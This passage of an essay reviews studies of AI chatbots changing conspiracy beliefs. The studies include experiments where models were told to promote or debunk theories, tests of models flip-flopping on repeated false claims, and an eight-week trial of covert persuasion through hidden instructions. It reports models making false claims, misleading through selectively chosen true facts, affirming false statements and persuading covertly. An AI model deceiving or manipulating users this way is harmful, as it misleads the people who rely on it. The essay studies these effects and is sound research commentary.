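| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

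In the first two experiments, promotion and debunking changed beliefs by about the same amount. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards. Models that made more false claims weren't clearly more persuasive. Gemini had the highest share of false claims and the smallest promotion effect of the three newer models in the table.

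The averages do not show that debunking and promotion changed people in different ways. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far. Promotion led many people to think there might be something in the theory, whereas debunking led a smaller number to largely abandon it.

Corrections also worked. After the promotion conversations, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had probably misled them and had another chatbot rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, from a chatbot that had the full transcript, and participants had to complete it before leaving the study. Allan Brooks, by contrast, had believed in his discovery for weeks before he chose to take it to Gemini.

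In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This cut the promotion effect by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. In 14.8% of the promotion conversations, the model didn't try to argue for the theory, and often began setting out the facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64% of the standard model's.

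An accurate chatbot can therefore mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention, as the strictly factual chatbot did in Chandra and colleagues' simulation. Among conversations in which the chatbot promoted a conspiracy theory, even the quarter with the most accurate claims raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. Instructing a chatbot to be accurate reduces the danger considerably, but checking each claim separately would miss much of the remaining danger.

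GPT-5.2, which the table leaves out, behaved very differently from the other models in the fourth experiment. When the researchers asked it to promote the theory, it tried to do so in only 21.4% of conversations, argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in 15.6%. Participants' belief fell by 14 points on average. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions. Companies have since released newer models, so these results are a poor guide to which company's chatbot is safest today.

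The participants were all unsure about their theory, so the experiments don't show whether a chatbot can make a committed believer more certain. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* suggests this may be difficult. In that study, an AI was instructed to either strengthen or weaken people's existing views on issues such as housing and immigration. Conversations meant to weaken views made people less confident for up to 21 days, but those meant to strengthen them had no detectable effect. People who are already confident have little room to become more so, which may explain part of the difference. The question remains open because the result conflicts with Rathje's finding that one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme.

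### What people would post

A belief community depends on what its members post. Someone who keeps posting proofs strengthens the shared account even if they privately doubt it. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues therefore asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and to say how likely they would be to share it. Participants did not publish the posts, because the researchers did not want to put more conspiracy theories online.

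Five language models rated each post from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it), and the researchers took the median. They combined this with the participant's likelihood of sharing:

weighted sharing = (stance − 50) × likelihood of sharing / 100

A post that scores 90 and has a 50% likelihood of being shared counts as +20. The participant's next post, with a score of 20 and the same likelihood of being shared, counts as −15. A strongly worded post that its writer would never share counts as zero.

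Debunking had a large effect on these posts. The proportion of participants who would probably share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would probably share one against it rose by 22.2. Promotion had a much smaller effect. The proportion who would probably share a supporting post rose by 8.8 points after conversations with Claude and 8.5 after those with Grok, but neither increase was quite statistically significant. It did not change significantly after conversations with Gemini, and it fell by 20.8 points after those with GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory anyway.

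In the full sample, debunking affected sharing 28 times as much as promotion did. Much of this difference comes from GPT-5.2's refusals, which lower the measured effect of promotion. When the chatbot followed its instructions, the ratio was about three to one, which is a better estimate of what happens when a chatbot argues for a theory.

The difference was just as large among people whose private belief hadn't moved in the direction the chatbot argued. Debunking can apparently make people more careful about what they post without changing their minds. This result is some of the strongest evidence against the claim that chatbots strengthen belief communities. If it holds outside the experiment, a chatbot that corrects people could reduce the number of posts in a community even if many members go on believing.

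The researchers suggest that people were being cautious, since most don't want to spread falsehoods and doing so can damage their reputation. In a conspiracy forum, though, arguing against the theory may be the greater risk to reputation. A member of The Great Awakening who posted a chatbot's excuse for Michael Flynn got praise, but one who posted its case against Q could expect annoyance. The experiment asked for a public post on an unnamed platform, so participants probably imagined a mixed audience. Repeating it with a post addressed to people who share the belief would be cheap and would show whether the asymmetry holds for that audience.

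### Chatbots without instructions to persuade

Most people who ask a chatbot about a conspiracy theory use one that has no instructions to promote or debunk it. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) examined how such chatbots responded in November 2024. They chose five old theories, including chemtrails and the claim that 9/11 was an inside job, and four then in the news, including the claim that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton. The researchers posed as a "casually curious" user and asked both neutral questions and leading ones, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?"

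The researchers tested ChatGPT 3.5, a small version of ChatGPT 4, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Perplexity and Grok-2 Mini, which they also tested in its "Fun Mode". The answers differed markedly between chatbots and between theories. The researchers describe the safeguards as very selective, and developers seemed to have taken most care over racism and national traumas such as 9/11. The models tested are now badly out of date, and xAI removed the button for Fun Mode a month after the tests. The method is still useful, because others could ask current chatbots the same questions and compare the answers.

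FitzGerald and colleagues worry that bluntly refusing to discuss a theory could be nearly as damaging as endorsing it, partly because corrections can backfire. The debunking experiments give little reason to expect factual corrections to backfire on average. They do suggest that a bare refusal misses a chance to change believers' minds, since a chatbot that calls a theory false without giving evidence persuades far fewer people than one that gives evidence.

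*AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a newer test in which researchers repeatedly gave seven models the same false statement. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of responses affirmed it, and some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it. The false statements included "a square has five sides", so the rates may be different for conspiracy theories.

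Even if a model rarely affirms a belief, a user who keeps asking can still get an affirmation. If each response were independent, a user who asked the worst model ten times would have a 73% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.877¹⁰). With the best model, the chance would be 0.8%. Responses in one conversation aren't independent, but the calculation shows why an average over all responses is a poor guide to the single answer a user decides to keep.

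### Eight weeks of unnoticed persuasion

A chatbot might also change beliefs slowly, through remarks too subtle for the user to notice. To test this, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service and recruited people to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. One group's chatbot then had hidden instructions to argue against the person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

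Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. For comparison, Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

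The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to make its case. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of its members never encountered the subject. This was after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect. The hidden instructions raised the proportion of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the estimated effect on those it reached is

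0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

which is about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered more openings got more than twice as many of these arguments and were no more persuaded. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words naming basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Users partly noticed what was happening. They rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The experiment is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change millions of opinions by rewriting a chatbot's instructions, at least on a subject that most users seldom raise. Simon (2026) similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that it may be hard to turn persuasive ability into influence outside a study. Tadepalli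 (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finding no evidence of AI persuasion "in the wild", even though the best models beat champion debaters in experiments. Brooks and others who spiralled are a partial exception, although nobody had set out to persuade them.

The experiment bears less directly on belief communities. Believers bring up the theory themselves, without a chatbot steering the conversation towards it. The experiment's chatbot also contradicted people's views, whereas the worry about sycophancy is that chatbots agree with them. In September 2026, only about 6% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. That average covers all users, including people like Brooks. Heavy users with a single obsession could account for a tiny share of all conversations but a large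 share of a forum's posts.

### Assigned chatbots and chosen ones

In all these experiments, the researchers decided how the chatbot would behave and gave people a subject or a reason to talk to it. Members of a belief community make these decisions themselves. They can use a chatbot built for believers or choose among ordinary ones. They can ask leading questions, as the QAnon follower did about Flynn. They can also try again if they dislike a reply, and post only the reply they prefer.

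Some results suggest that people would choose a chatbot that agrees with them. Participants in Costello and colleagues' first experiment found the chatbot that promoted a conspiracy theory more collaborative than the one that debunked it, rated its arguments as stronger, and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the promoting one. They couldn't choose a chatbot for a second conversation, so nobody knows how many would have gone back to the one that agreed. Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in whichever direction the chatbot argued, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less.

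Selection could make a community's discussion one-sided even if chatbots reduce belief on average. Suppose 100 members of a forum ask about a theory, and 80 get an answer against it while 20 get one in its favour. If their beliefs changed by the averages in the first experiment, the mean change would be

0.8 × (−12.1) + 0.2 × 13.6 ≈ −7 points

But if only the 20 favourable answers appeared on the forum, its other readers would see 20 apparent confirmations and no contradictions. The effect on those readers could then outweigh the effect on the people who asked. The sharing experiment gives a reason to expect that some of the other 80 people would post their doubts, if the forum's members tolerate dissent.

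People also use their freedom to look for disagreement. Brooks took his theory to a second chatbot, and one Spiralist stopped believing in ChatGPT's consciousness after consulting Claude. Both were already looking for another opinion, but someone who thinks mainstream chatbots are part of the plot might not seek one. Free choice could therefore increase differences between members, with doubters leaving sooner and the rest becoming more certain. The doubters' departure would raise the average belief of those who remain even if no individual's belief grew stronger.

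### The experiment that would close the gap

To find out how chatbots affect a community, researchers would have to let people choose how to use them, then follow both the users and the people who read their posts. They could recruit people who already take part in conspiracy forums and place them in many small discussion groups on a new platform. They would then randomly assign each group one of three arrangements: no chatbot, a single chatbot instructed to be accurate, or a free choice of several ordinary chatbots. In the last arrangement, members could phrase their own questions, try again and decide what to post.

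The researchers would record the chats and posts and measure every member's belief each week for several months, including members who left or never used a chatbot. Comparing free choice with no chatbot would show whether ordinary chatbots strengthen the community, and comparing free choice with the assigned chatbot would show how much the members' choices matter. Changes in belief among people who only read the posts would show whether one member's conversations with a chatbot affect the others.

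Randomising individuals within a group wouldn't work, because one member's chatbot answer would reach people who were supposed to have no chatbot. Randomising groups requires more participants, since members who talk to one another are not independent cases. The effective sample size is roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where N is the number of people, m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between members' changes in belief. With groups of 20 and a modest ρ of 0.05, 3,000 participants would provide about as much information as 1,540 independent ones.

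Velez and colleagues have shown that researchers can run a chatbot service for three months, keep thousands of people using it and record what they discuss. It would be harder to persuade suspicious people to let academics read their chats, and to stop the control groups from using chatbots elsewhere. Groups created for a study would also lack the history, moderators and loyalties of a real forum. The researchers wouldn't need to tell any chatbot to promote a theory, but they would need rules for stepping in if someone began to spiral.

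If belief fell both in groups assigned an accurate chatbot and in groups whose members chose their own, the correction experiments would be a fair guide to ordinary use. If belief fell with the assigned chatbot but rose when members chose their own, making one company's chatbot more accurate might do little to lower belief in the community, because members could use another.
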